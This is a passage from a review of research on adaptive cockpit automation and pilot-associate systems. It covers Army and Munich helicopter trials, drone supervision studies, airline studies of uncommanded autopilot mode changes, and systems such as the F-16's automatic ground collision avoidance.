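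Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, studied people who used automated advice to control uncrewed vehicles. They note that showing more of a system's reasoning typically helps people decide more accurately when to follow its advice, but can also make them more likely to agree with it. A full explanation of a spot report could therefore help a copilot catch an error, or persuade him to approve a report he should have questioned.

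Tatasciore and colleagues also tested letting people choose how much reasoning to see. This choice did not make people more accurate than a fixed setting. The Army has proposed showing explanations on request, and this result weakens the hope that pilots will ask for them when they most need them. A display on request might still save attention during the rest of the flight.

The content of an explanation probably matters as much as the amount. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, a conceptual paper, argues that a display helps if it shows the pilot what information the system has, why it gives its advice, what it will do next and how uncertain it is. Disclosing information without selecting it this way can add to workload. The Army's panel mainly showed that a workload estimate had crossed a threshold. A message such as "Report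 sent: contact to the north, one sensor only" would give the copilot something to check against the view from his window.

### The arrangement that the experiment left out

In the imposed blocks, only the software could move tasks between itself and the pilot, so the experiment did not test full dynamic function allocation.

| Arrangement | Can the software move a task without asking? | Can the pilot move a task? | Part of the Army experiment? |
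|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted takeovers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Imposed takeovers without pilot control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full dynamic function allocation | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparison therefore changed two things at once: in imposed takeovers, the software acted without asking first, and the pilot lost control over his tasks. If the pilots objected mainly to not being asked, an associate that acts on its own would have the same problem. If they objected mainly to being unable to take a task back, a button to reclaim it might solve most of the problem.

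An experiment could separate the two by adding a block in which the software takes tasks without asking and the pilot can reclaim any of them at once. It could also record which takeovers a pilot accepts in one block, then repeat them at the same points in a later block without asking him. Both blocks would then contain the same amount of help, whereas the Army's blocks may not have.

The usual ten-level scale makes this missing arrangement easy to overlook because it runs in a single line from human control to machine control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats the amount of automation and the amount of human control as separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both. An associate is supposed to be high on both, whereas the Army's imposed blocks combined considerable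 automation with very little human control.

Research outside the cockpit suggests that the power to override matters. Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) combined experiments on adaptive automation in industrial settings, published between 2000 and 2025. It found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust was healthier when the person's state or an event triggered the change, when people could see what was happening, and when they could override it quickly. Switching triggered by a drop in performance could damage trust if it was opaque or badly timed.

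This evidence supports letting a system take the initiative under certain conditions. It also fits poorly with the Army report's advice to hide the system's reasoning. But Johnson drew on many kinds of industrially relevant work, where a person may have more time to override the system than a helicopter crew under fire.

Vogl and colleagues would reserve imposed takeovers for emergencies, such as an imminent collision or a loss of control. They also propose that the system justify the takeover and give the pilot a quick way to regain control. These proposals are reasonable and resemble the exception that Parasuraman and colleagues made in 1992 for immediate threats to life. The experiment included no such emergency and gave pilots no way to regain control, so it cannot show how well the proposals would work.

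### Letting people choose

Adaptable automation gives the pilot more control than accepted takeovers do, because he moves tasks without waiting for a suggestion. In her review *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Calhoun (2022) found very few experiments that compared it directly with adaptive automation. In those few, people preferred adaptable automation, performed better with it and, more surprisingly, felt they had less work.

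The last result conflicts with the usual objection that choosing a setting adds work for an overtaxed pilot. Perhaps choosing takes less effort than keeping up with a system that makes its own changes. A copilot who hands over the spot report himself doesn't have to wonder later whether he or the system is handling it. Perceived workload can also fall when people feel in control, even if they press more buttons, so it would be useful to know whether the pilots had more attention for other tasks.

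The review supports giving people authority over their tasks, but it does not settle whether an associate should have authority too. Calhoun recommends research on hybrids of the two approaches, and full dynamic function allocation is one. She also recommends interfaces that let people and automation set up working agreements, an idea close to the delegation Miller and Parasuraman proposed.

However, *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research in which people were overconfident and inaccurate when they estimated their own performance and workload. A copilot who thinks he is coping will not hand over the report, even if the button is easy to use. Accepted takeovers solve part of this problem, because the software detects the overload and the copilot only has to answer. But he can still refuse help he needs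 because he thinks he is coping.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a US Air Force experiment on controlling several drones at once, which compared automatic camera transitions with ones the operator could partly control. Operators had to switch from one drone's camera to another's. In the fully automatic version, the display pulled back to an overhead view for two seconds and then spent about five seconds flying in to the new camera. In the semi-automatic version, the operator could steer the overhead view and decide when to fly in. A third version cut directly from one camera to the other.

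The results favoured a transition over a cut, and suggested that operators should control the overhead part themselves. But Ruff and Calhoun point out that a longer overhead view in the automatic version might have worked just as well. Operators may have benefited from the extra time to look around rather than from the control itself. The same doubt applies to accepted takeovers, because a pilot who answers a suggestion gets a moment's notice before the system takes over the task. A short warning before an imposed takeover might provide some of the same benefit without requiring an answer.

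Another of these experiments had operators plan routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longest when automation was high, because they spent time checking an imperfect aid's advice. The same can happen in a cockpit when the system asks for approval. The copilot may save little time if he checks a drafted spot report thoroughly, but approving it at a glance adds little protection against an error.

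In later experiments in the series, operators assigned jobs to drones and then rerouted them. They finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload produced further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Ruff and Calhoun warn that detailed adjustments to the level of automation during a mission could cancel out the relief they are meant to bring. In full dynamic function allocation, the copilot would have to keep track of many combinations of automation levels, only some of which he had chosen.

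## Associate systems tested by pilots in simulators and in flight

Desktop experiments move simple tasks between a person and a machine, but a cockpit associate would have to do this while a crew flies low, talks on the radio and looks for the enemy. A few programmes have let pilots try an associate under such conditions, mostly in simulators. The best-known trial, of the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in 1998, did not include task allocation, so its pilots were judging displays that rearranged themselves, not an associate that took over tasks.

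### The 1998 simulator trial

In February and March 1998, four crews of two pilots flew in Boeing's full-mission simulator, which had a complete cockpit and a dome that showed the outside world. People played the operations centre, the artillery and up to three wingmen, and crews received new orders during their missions. Before the tests, pilots averaged 13.9 hours in the classroom and 10.8 hours in the simulator over two weeks.

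Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes and four full missions of an hour to an hour and a half. They had the associate for half of the scenarios and half of the missions. In the rest, they had the same advanced sensors, radios and targeting equipment, but not the software that linked this equipment to a model of the crew's tasks. This is a fairer comparison than one between a new cockpit and an old one. The order of the full missions varied between crews, so practice should not have favoured either cockpit.

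Workload on the TLX questionnaire averaged 57 out of 100 without the associate and 46 with it. Ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46, and ratings of physical demand from 54 to 40. Physical demand probably fell because the map zoomed in on threats automatically, so pilots had fewer buttons to press.

Miller reports that the overall difference is statistically significant across the eight pilots. But two pilots in the same helicopter face the same threats, so their ratings are not independent. If the crew is the proper unit, the sample is only four crews. Even if all four reported less workload with the associate, there would be a one in eight chance of four crews agreeing in either direction if the associate made no difference.

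Pilots also rated their own effectiveness more than half a point higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, when they had the associate. But their ratings of their own performance on the TLX scale did not differ reliably between the two cockpits. Miller suggests that pilots may have judged themselves by how well they should have done with the cockpit they had. He published these ratings, which reflect only the crews' opinions of their work, before analysts had finished with the measured performance data.

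The pilots rated the display software as almost always predictable and said it frequently gave them the right information at the right time. Three of its four display behaviours met the standard set beforehand, an average usefulness rating of 3.5 out of 5. The pilots said they overrode or corrected the displays between "seldom" and "now and then".

All eight pilots could turn off any of the behaviours, but they left every one on during the full missions. Miller takes this as a sign of trust. It is better evidence than a questionnaire answer because it records what the pilots did. But pilots who have come to test a system have little reason to switch part of it off for an hour. The group was also small. If 30% of Army pilots were inclined to turn something off, a group of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time.

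The predictability rating is also hard to generalize to takeovers. A pilot can learn in two weeks that a weapons page appears when an attack begins, but a takeover would depend on a workload estimate he cannot see.

### Why pilots put up with wrong guesses

The simulation included intent estimation only for "actions on contact", a set of tasks that begins when a crew meets an enemy. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), pilots rated how often the software started this set. The average rating was 4.15 ("frequently") when their intentions or the situation made starting the set appropriate, and 2.40 (between "seldom" and "now and then") when they meant to continue past the threat.

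The crews accepted the system despite these errors. Miller thinks its predictability and the four-button display of current tasks may have helped. Pilots rated the buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, though some complained of too little training with them. No crew flew the associate without the buttons, so the trial could not measure how much the buttons helped crews tolerate the errors.

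The minor consequences of an error probably mattered at least as much. A wrong guess might replace the route on the map with threat symbols, which is annoying, but the pilot can see the mistake and correct it. He could not have recalled a spot report sent on the same guess. In the earlier rule for acting or asking, *W*, the harm from an unwanted action, was small in this trial, so fairly frequent errors were acceptable.

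The missions may also have made the software look better than it was. Suppose it responds to 80% of the contacts a crew wants to deal with and 25% of those the crew wants to pass. These percentages are invented, since the rating scale has none. If the crew wants to deal with 75 contacts out of 100, the software responds to 60 of them and to about 6 of the other 25, so 91% of its responses are welcome. If the crew is trying to slip through unseen and wants to deal with only 25, the software responds to 20 of them and to about 19 of the other 75, so only about half of its responses are welcome.

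Before the flight tests, the developers set out to reduce errors by making window positions more predictable, controlling the map more finely, and stopping the software from starting "actions on contact" when a crew was already making a deliberate attack.

### From the simulator to the Apache

The associate first flew in October 1998, in a modified Apache Longbow. Boeing (1998) announced six months of flight tests, with full demonstrations at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground the following January and February. The helicopter was still flying there in late July, when Boeing (1999) said it had logged more than 90 hours and would fly about 50 more. The flights simulated combat missions and used night-vision sensors. Reporters and military leaders came to Yuma to fly in the aircraft.

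In October, a further release from Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 successful sorties over two months of testing. It said that the associate could "initiate actions on contact" and that the pilot could accept or reject any action it suggested. The quoted phrase may refer only to rearranging the displays, which the start of a set of tasks called "actions on contact" had triggered in the simulator, although it sounds like an imposed takeover. Suggestions that the pilot can reject are at most offers of an accepted takeover.

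Boeing did not say whether its engineers had added task allocation for the flights, and the releases contain no pilot ratings. Miller and Dorneich write that associate systems could act on communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons, and did so when the operator permitted it. But they are describing the whole family of programmes, so their account does not establish what the Apache's crews experienced.

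The Army and Boeing then passed the results on to Boeing's programme for an unmanned combat aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program*. Much of the technology could be used in such an aircraft, but the lessons about sharing a cockpit were less useful there.

### Takeovers in the Munich simulator

Lenz and Onken's *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* describes earlier simulator tests at the Bundeswehr University Munich of an assistant for military transport aircraft. Brand and Schulte later tested a helicopter associate there that, unlike the assistant in the 1998 trial, could take over tasks without asking. Military helicopter pilots flew complex missions with it, and Brand and Schulte then reviewed 45 of its interventions in detail with the crews. Their article doesn't give the number of pilots or the total number of interventions,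 so readers cannot calculate how often the associate stepped in per hour.

In one case, a commander forgot to send an unmanned aircraft to scout the next leg of the helicopter's route. He was busy with another aircraft's reconnaissance, and the associate predicted a workload peak if he also had to plan the missing task. It therefore switched the mission planner, a separate program, to making proposals by itself. The planner proposed the forgotten reconnaissance, and the associate accepted it on the commander's behalf because the leg was directly ahead. The commander rated this intervention as very helpful and appropriate for such a risky moment.

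The associate completed one pilot's after-takeoff checklist as enemy troops approached the landing zone. He was also content. On a scale from 1 to 7, he gave 6 each for how supported he felt, the timing and how reasonable the intervention was, and 5 for how clear the associate's strategy was.

Ratings of all 45 interventions follow the same pattern:

| Pilots' judgment | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
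| The type of intervention suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| The pilot felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| The pilot clearly understood the type of intervention | 78% |
| The associate did not support the pilot enough | 14% |
| The associate took away too much work | 11% |

Pilots judged that 93% of the 45 interventions suited the situation but clearly understood only 78%, so they approved of at least seven that they did not clearly understand. In Lee and See's terms, they had reason to trust the associate's performance or its purpose without a good grasp of its process. That may be enough while the associate is right, but a pilot who doesn't understand what it has done will find its errors harder to correct.

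The table combines on-screen messages with full takeovers, and pilots may well find a reminder easier to understand than a task that has disappeared from their list. Separate percentages for each type of intervention would be more informative about imposed takeovers than any of the overall percentages.

Brand and Schulte claim that the associate prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times. For example, it lowered forgotten landing gear just before touchdown and replanned a route shortly before the enemy would have detected the aircraft. No crew flew the same missions without the associate, so it is less certain that the helicopter would otherwise have been lost. A crew on its own might have noticed the gear in the last seconds, or checked more carefully from the start because they knew no software would do it for them.

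The researchers openly accepted that they could not repeat events exactly, because they wanted realistic missions and expert pilots. They made no hypotheses. Their cases show that an associate can recognise a forgotten task and complete it in time. Measuring how many accidents this prevents would require a comparison with unaided crews.

### Flight tests in which the pilot holds the switch

Later flight tests have mostly let the pilot decide when automation takes over. *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System on the RASCAL* (2016) describes an Army Black Hawk that could find its way past obstacles, avoid threats and pick out safe landing areas. This is adaptable automation, in the terms used here, because the pilots could switch between autonomous and conventional control, and could redirect the aircraft at any time.

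In another demonstration in October 2018, an aircraft equipped with ALIAS, an automation system sponsored by DARPA, hovered almost without moving for several minutes in adverse winds. A pilot on board supervised it through special hand controls and a tablet he had first used three days earlier (DARPA, 2018). That is an encouraging sign that the system is easy to use, but three days is far too short for a pilot to learn the software's weaknesses.

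Sikorsky's MATRIX, the software on board, came closer to full dynamic function allocation than the hover suggests, since hovering on a pilot's instruction shows only the pilot handing over a task. Breaking Defense (2018) reported that MATRIX was always at least partly on, and monitored the crew even under full manual control. The crew could give it more or fewer tasks from moment to moment, and it could take over if they were about to crash. Its uninstructed takeovers were therefore limited to the kind of emergency in which even cautious designers accept them, and for which some aircraft already carry automatic collision avoidance.

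### Trust in an optionally piloted aircraft

A Canadian case study, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), examines when pilots take tasks back from the software. It reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The two-seat light aeroplane could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. The safety pilot could engage or disengage the software. The researchers describe no case in which the software took over a task unasked.

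The flights were analysed with a model that has two variables, the pilot's trust in the software and a threshold, which is the trust that the situation demands. The pilot takes over when the threshold rises above his trust. For example, if his trust stays at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.3 while taxiing and 0.8 just before touchdown, he takes over on landing even though he trusts the software as much as before.

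The test crews reported a similar pattern. The threshold was lowest while taxiing, rose during takeoff and was highest on landing. During takeoff, the safety pilot kept his hand over the switch to disengage the software. In cruise, the software flew more smoothly and precisely than he did, and trust slowly grew.

Test pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste, although the engineers considered that it was performing as it should. Researchers who measured distrust by counting how often pilots take control back would wrongly include these interventions, which came from impatience rather than fear.

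To measure how the aircraft responded, the crew had to rock it back and forth at increasing speeds. The test pilots knew that the software had finer control than they did, but they tolerated larger and faster movements when they flew these tests themselves. Their willingness to let the software act therefore depended on more than their belief in its skill.

The trust curves are weak evidence. Two test pilots and three engineers drew them afterwards from recordings, using clues such as the pilot's body language and when he disengaged the software, so the curves can't explain why he disengaged it. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, which developed the software, and Hou had led the development of the trust model. The pilots' hand positions and their choices in the rocking tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's later estimate of trust.

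### STAR-SKY and associates that learn

In the STAR-SKY trial, participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter against several ground targets. They also had to refuel in the air, avoid missiles and use information from a drone. They had ten minutes to practise with the controls and another ten to practise the mission. Each then flew six sessions under three conditions: no assistance, an autopilot they could switch on, and an AI that recommended taking control of the aircraft. The AI took control only if the participant accepted its recommendation.

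| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that dynamic allocation improved performance and reduced mental demand, but practice could account for part of this. They list the sessions in a fixed order of no assistance, autopilot and AI, repeated once. The mission scenario stayed the same apart from details such as coordinates and call signs. On average, people therefore had one more session of practice before flying with the AI than before flying with the autopilot. If practice alone added 7.5 points per session, it would explain the whole difference in performance between the AI and the autopilot.

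The AI could also fly the aircraft to the next goal, while the autopilot controlled only altitude and heading. Some of the benefit may come from this extra ability rather than from the AI's timing.

Paul and colleagues do not state how many people took part. The percentages of missed strikes would fit 24 targets per condition, such as eight flights with three targets each. If that is right, people missed three targets with the autopilot and two with the AI.

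The simulator can also run an automatic mode, in which the AI takes control by itself when the situation meets preset criteria, but the six sessions did not include it. The trial did not measure trust either, although the researchers list it among the factors they hope to study.

The full STAR design uses machine learning to predict whether a person or a machine should have each task. The trial used what the researchers call a simplified autonomous agent, so it did not test an associate built on a learned model. Miller and Dorneich say that most teams on earlier programmes speculated about using learning, but few could afford it. One exception was the Learning System for Pilot Aiding, which derived new plans from examples of what pilots did.

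A trial would be harder to interpret if the associate itself learned. The helicopter crews of 1998 had two weeks to learn how the displays behaved, and that behavior did not change afterward. An associate that adapted to each crew might fit them better every week but still lose its high rating for predictability, because what pilots learned about it in training would go out of date.

### Few pilots, short exposure and evaluators with a stake

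Realistic trials are nevertheless worth their expense. Miller and Dorneich found that users' first ideas about how they wanted to work with an associate often changed after even a short time with a real one. A survey of pilots who have only heard such a system described is therefore a poor guide to how they would use it. Full missions also produce awkward cases that a desktop task leaves out, such as a crew that sees a threat and decides to ignore it.

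In the 1998 tests, each crew flew with the associate for only between four and nine hours, not counting training. Crews could notice a badly placed window in that time, but the tests could hardly show how they would behave after months of use.

Detecting rare failures takes even more flying. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Even if 91 sorties passed without a harmful takeover, the true rate could still be about one in 30, which no army would accept in service.

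The people who evaluated these systems had usually helped to build them. Miller worked for Honeywell, a member of Boeing's team, and his co-author worked for Boeing. Benes and Robertson, also Boeing employees, described the simulation tests in *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, and Robertson described the flight tests in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*. Brand and Schulte designed the Munich associate that they evaluated.

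The builders' involvement does not make the results false. Miller published the wrong guesses too, and Brand and Schulte published the interventions that pilots found unclear. But builders also choose the missions, train the pilots and write the questions. In the 1998 scenarios the displays had many occasions to rearrange themselves, because crews could not have judged this behaviour without seeing it. A month of routine flying might have given a less favourable impression.

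Adding just one condition to the 1998 design would be enough to test what it left out. Each crew could fly with the equipment alone, with displays that rearrange themselves, and with an associate that also takes over tasks, in an order that varies between crews. Outside evaluators could choose the missions, including long quiet ones, and record every takeover the crew reversed or failed to notice.

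## What studies of airline cockpits show about surprise

Unlike the pilots in the associate trials, airline crews have routinely flown for decades with automation that sometimes acts without being told to. An airliner's autopilot works in modes. One mode holds a chosen rate of climb, another holds a chosen heading, and the most automated modes follow a whole route stored in the flight management system. Pilots usually choose the mode, but the automation also changes it by itself, because the aircraft has reached a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Researchers call this an uncommanded mode change.

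When the automation changes mode on its own, it takes a limited form of system initiative. It is already flying the aircraft, so the change affects how it does that task and doesn't take a new one from the pilot. But the pilot may still think it is doing what it did before, much like a copilot who doesn't know that the software has sent his spot report.

### One uncommanded mode change, step by step

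*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) describes a mode change that often confuses crews during descent. The pilots have entered the route, altitudes and speeds into the flight management system and engaged its vertical navigation function, VNAV. The system has calculated a descent path that allows for the forecast wind. A strip at the top of the main flight display shows "VNAV PTH", which means the automation is holding the aircraft on that path.

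The tailwind then turns out to be stronger than forecast. On a three-degree path, an aircraft with a ground speed of 300 knots has to descend about 1,600 feet a minute. With 30 knots more tailwind, it has to descend about 1,750 feet a minute. The automation lowers the nose to stay on the path, and the aircraft speeds up.

The software allows this only up to 15 knots above the planned speed or 11 knots below the aircraft's maximum operating speed, depending on altitude. It also lets the aircraft drift up to 150 feet above the path. If the aircraft would have to exceed the speed limit to stay within 150 feet, the software switches to another mode, VNAV SPD, which controls the speed and stops following the path.

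On the display strip, "PTH" changes to "SPD". The message "DRAG REQUIRED" may appear on the unit where the pilots typed in the route, but Albano and colleagues point out that such messages appear only after the problem has arisen. The display strip is also easy to miss. Eye-tracking research they cite found that pilots looked at it less than 5% of the time.

The software has kept the aircraft from going too fast, as designed. But a pilot who missed the three letters still expects to cross the next waypoint at the required altitude. He may arrive too high, and may have to abandon the approach.

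### What pilots reported and what trainees did

Sarter and Woods (1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*) used a questionnaire to ask 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average.

Twenty-eight of the reports concerned uncommanded mode changes. Most often, the pilot had selected a climb or descent rate that pushed the speed out of its permitted range, and the autopilot had switched modes to correct the speed. The climb or descent rate could then change dramatically although neither pilot had touched anything.

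Almost twice as many reports, 54, were about the computer rejecting what pilots typed. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats. A cockpit whose systems never acted on their own would therefore still surprise pilots a good deal.

Automation can also surprise a crew by failing to act. In nine reports, the aircraft did not begin its descent at the planned point. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet, as air traffic control had instructed, but had left the computer's cruising altitude at the original 31,000 feet. The aircraft flew past the planned descent point, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert in air traffic control.

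Six reports described pilots having trouble taking back control. During one final descent, a controller suddenly asked the crew to hold their altitude and turn through 90 degrees. The autopilot had already locked on to the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, and the buttons for holding altitude and selecting a heading had no effect. The pilots finally turned off all the automation. In full dynamic function allocation, the pilot's power to reclaim a task is supposed to balance the system's power to take one. That power is much less useful if the pilot has to find an unfamiliar way to use it or give up all the system's help at once.

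Sarter also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. They mastered the basics quickly, but in the later sessions they still had trouble keeping track of mode changes they hadn't commanded and picturing the descent the computer had calculated. A pilot could correctly describe how the automatic throttle behaved during takeoff and climb, but have trouble applying that knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

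The trainees and the experienced pilots had the same difficulties, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But both groups flew a single type of aircraft, and only 15% of the pilots who received the questionnaire replied. Pilots with a striking incident to report were probably more likely to answer. The reports are a useful list of what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does.

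### Three conditions for surprise

After several more studies, Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprise is most likely when, at the same time, the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the pilot has gaps in understanding how it works, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

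All three conditions can be present in the descent with the tailwind. The mode changes without an instruction, the pilot may not know about the 150-foot limit, and the main sign of the change is three letters on a display. Woods and Sarter based their conclusion on surveys, simulations, incidents and accidents, not on an experiment that varied one condition at a time, so they give no estimate of how much surprise would remain with excellent feedback.

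They also found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. For example, a pilot notices that the aircraft has flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then he may have little time to recover. With a spot report, he would not get even this late warning, because the helicopter flies the same way whether or not the software has sent it. An associate that takes over communications has to make up for this with a clearer display or an announcement.

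A questionnaire study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, examined the gaps in pilots' understanding. They gave airline pilots short descriptions of automation behaving unexpectedly, although nothing had failed, and asked what had caused it. Each of the 178 pilots with usable answers saw three of five events:

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
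|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Did not turn when told to just after takeoff | 48% |
| Kept its old heading after a change of runway | 29% |
| Missed a required altitude on a programmed descent | 21% |

The first event is easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand would overshoot for the same reason. The second has no equivalent in manual flight. As the aircraft nears its target altitude, the autopilot enters a mode for levelling off there and stops responding to new altitudes. The last two events depend on calculations that the flight management system does not display.

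Neither flight hours nor time spent flying automated aircraft predicted who could explain the events. Pilots who wrote down how to fix the problem but not why it happened got no credit, so some of the low scorers might have coped well in the air. Still, ordinary experience does not seem to be enough for pilots to understand automation that acts on hidden calculations, and an associate's estimates of workload and intent would also be hidden.

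### Nagoya and the FAA's findings

In April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed on approach to Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was pushing the control column forward to continue the descent, while the autopilot, in the mode for abandoning a landing, was adjusting the tailplane to raise the nose. Pilots and automation also worked against each other in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, though the software was different. Nagoya and other accidents and incidents prompted the FAA (1996) to study how crews interact with automation.

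The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) updated that study for the FAA. Its members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and universities, and included Sarter and Woods. They reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports that pilots and controllers had filed. They also used data that trained observers had collected on 9,155 ordinary flights.

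They found that pilots still got confused about autopilot modes, although manufacturers had changed some displays and many airlines had put more emphasis on modes in training. Pilots' errors in selecting a mode were a factor in 27% of the accidents, or about seven of the 26. This figure does not measure the harm done when automation changes mode by itself, but airlines said in interviews that such changes were common.

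Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change, but the group found from the observers' notes that correct callouts and cross-checks did not completely prevent confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what the automation would do, drawing on more knowledge and more thorough briefings than their procedures required. Several airlines thought they had emphasised modes so much that pilots watched the mode labels at the expense of where the aircraft was going.

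Airline crews avoided trouble by anticipating what the automation would do. The Munich associate's spoken announcements should help a pilot know what has just happened, but they do less to help him anticipate the next takeover, so designers have reason to be wary of relying on announcements.

### How often surprise happens

Albano and colleagues also surveyed 145 Brazilian airline pilots, 81% of whom flew the Boeing 737. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a news article, credits what appears to be the same survey to Joris Field of the National Aerospace Library. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions in their last year of flying. A third reported none, and about half reported one to three. Most thought the final stages of flight were the riskiest. The modes that had confused them most often were versions of VNAV, with VNAV SPD the most common.

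The average is less precise than it looks because pilots chose from ranges such as "1–3" and "4–6". Replacing each range with its midpoint gives almost exactly 2.01. One pilot who chose "more than 20" had answered elsewhere that he rarely experienced mode confusion. The pilots were volunteers, recruited through the website and social networks of an airline's pilots' association and through message groups.

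In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts report a similar figure for a broader category. They surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found about three automation surprises per pilot a year. These rarely had serious consequences, and fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. In Brazil, 56% of pilots said their last confusion had not affected the flight, while 28% had to correct their climb or descent and another 8% had an unstable approach or abandoned the landing.

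Woods and Sarter attribute the mild consequences of surprises largely to pilots' expertise, including the workarounds that crews and airlines develop for awkward features, so mild consequences don't necessarily mean that the automation is forgiving. Expertise may also explain a contrast between the surveys. Only 12% of the Brazilian pilots with fewer than 4,000 flight hours had gone a year without a mode confusion, compared with 53% of those with more than 12,000. Yet experience did not help pilots explain the automation in the study by Mauro and colleagues. Experienced pilots may have learned which modes to avoid or watch closely without learning how those modes work. They may also notice or remember fewer of their confusions.

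All these surveys count only the surprises that pilots noticed, so they leave out mode changes that went unnoticed. In Brazil, 113 pilots said they had discovered their last confusion themselves, 24 said a colleague had pointed it out, and only two credited an alert.

### Why these figures give no rate for takeovers

To estimate how often an associate would surprise a pilot, researchers would need to know how many times the automation acted by itself and how many times it surprised someone. Suppose that a pilot makes 300 flights a year and that uncommanded mode changes surprise him twice. If there are ten such changes per flight, one in 1,500 surprises him. If there is only one per flight, the figure is one in 150. An associate that took over five tasks per flight would surprise him once a year at the first rate and ten times at the second. The surveys are equally consistent with both rates,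 and some of the confusions they count began with a pilot's own mistake.

Incident reports have the same limitation, because pilots decide what to report. The 2013 group also chose accidents and incidents that involved managing the flight path, and it warned that its percentages do not show how often such problems arise in service.

There is also no comparison with similar automation that doesn't act on its own. Researchers could make this comparison in a simulator by having some crews approve each mode change before it takes effect. Those crews might be surprised less often, or they might approve changes without reading them. Researchers would have to exempt changes that protect the aircraft from flying too fast or too slowly, since those may be needed before the crew can respond.

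### From mode changes to an associate

The airline evidence casts doubt on the high ratings for predictability that the Army's helicopter associate received in its brief 1998 trial. The airline pilots who replied to Sarter and Woods had far more experience with their aircraft, yet the automation still surprised many of them. Unusual combinations of settings and events are unlikely to occur in a short trial.

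An associate would also be harder to predict than VNAV. With the same settings, wind and flight path, VNAV should change mode at the same point for any pilot, but an associate's choice also depends on its estimates of the pilot's workload and intent. Billings and Woods objected to adaptive automation partly because it is unpredictable, and the airline studies support that part of their objection most directly, although none of the studies tested an associate.

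But a model of the pilot's intent could also prevent some surprises. The autopilot at Nagoya could not represent what the first officer was trying to do. An associate could treat a steady push on the control column as evidence that he wanted to land, and either stop opposing him or ask him. It could detect that a crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet and offer to correct the altitude in the computer. In both cases it would have to infer the intention correctly. An associate that treated an accidental push as a decision to land could cause a new kind of accident, which pilots used to ordinary autopilots would have trouble foreseeing.

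## Aircraft systems in service that take control from the pilot

Some aircraft already take control from pilots without waiting for permission. US Air Force F-16s can pull up automatically to avoid hitting the ground. MCAS, software in the Boeing 737 MAX, can push the nose down while a pilot is flying by hand, and it did so wrongly before two fatal crashes. Garmin Autoland can land a private or business aircraft when the pilot has stopped responding. Each system performs only one task, so none is an associate, but all three can take over in real flight, where a mistake can kill people.

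### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they don't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. A fighter pilot may lose track of which way is up, or pass out during a hard turn. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when a collision is imminent, levels the wings and pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity), then returns control once the danger has passed.

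Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that warnings were not enough, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond and a disoriented one may make the wrong manoeuvre. A takeover that the pilot had to accept first would have the same weakness, so collision avoidance is the most extreme case for Rouse's argument.

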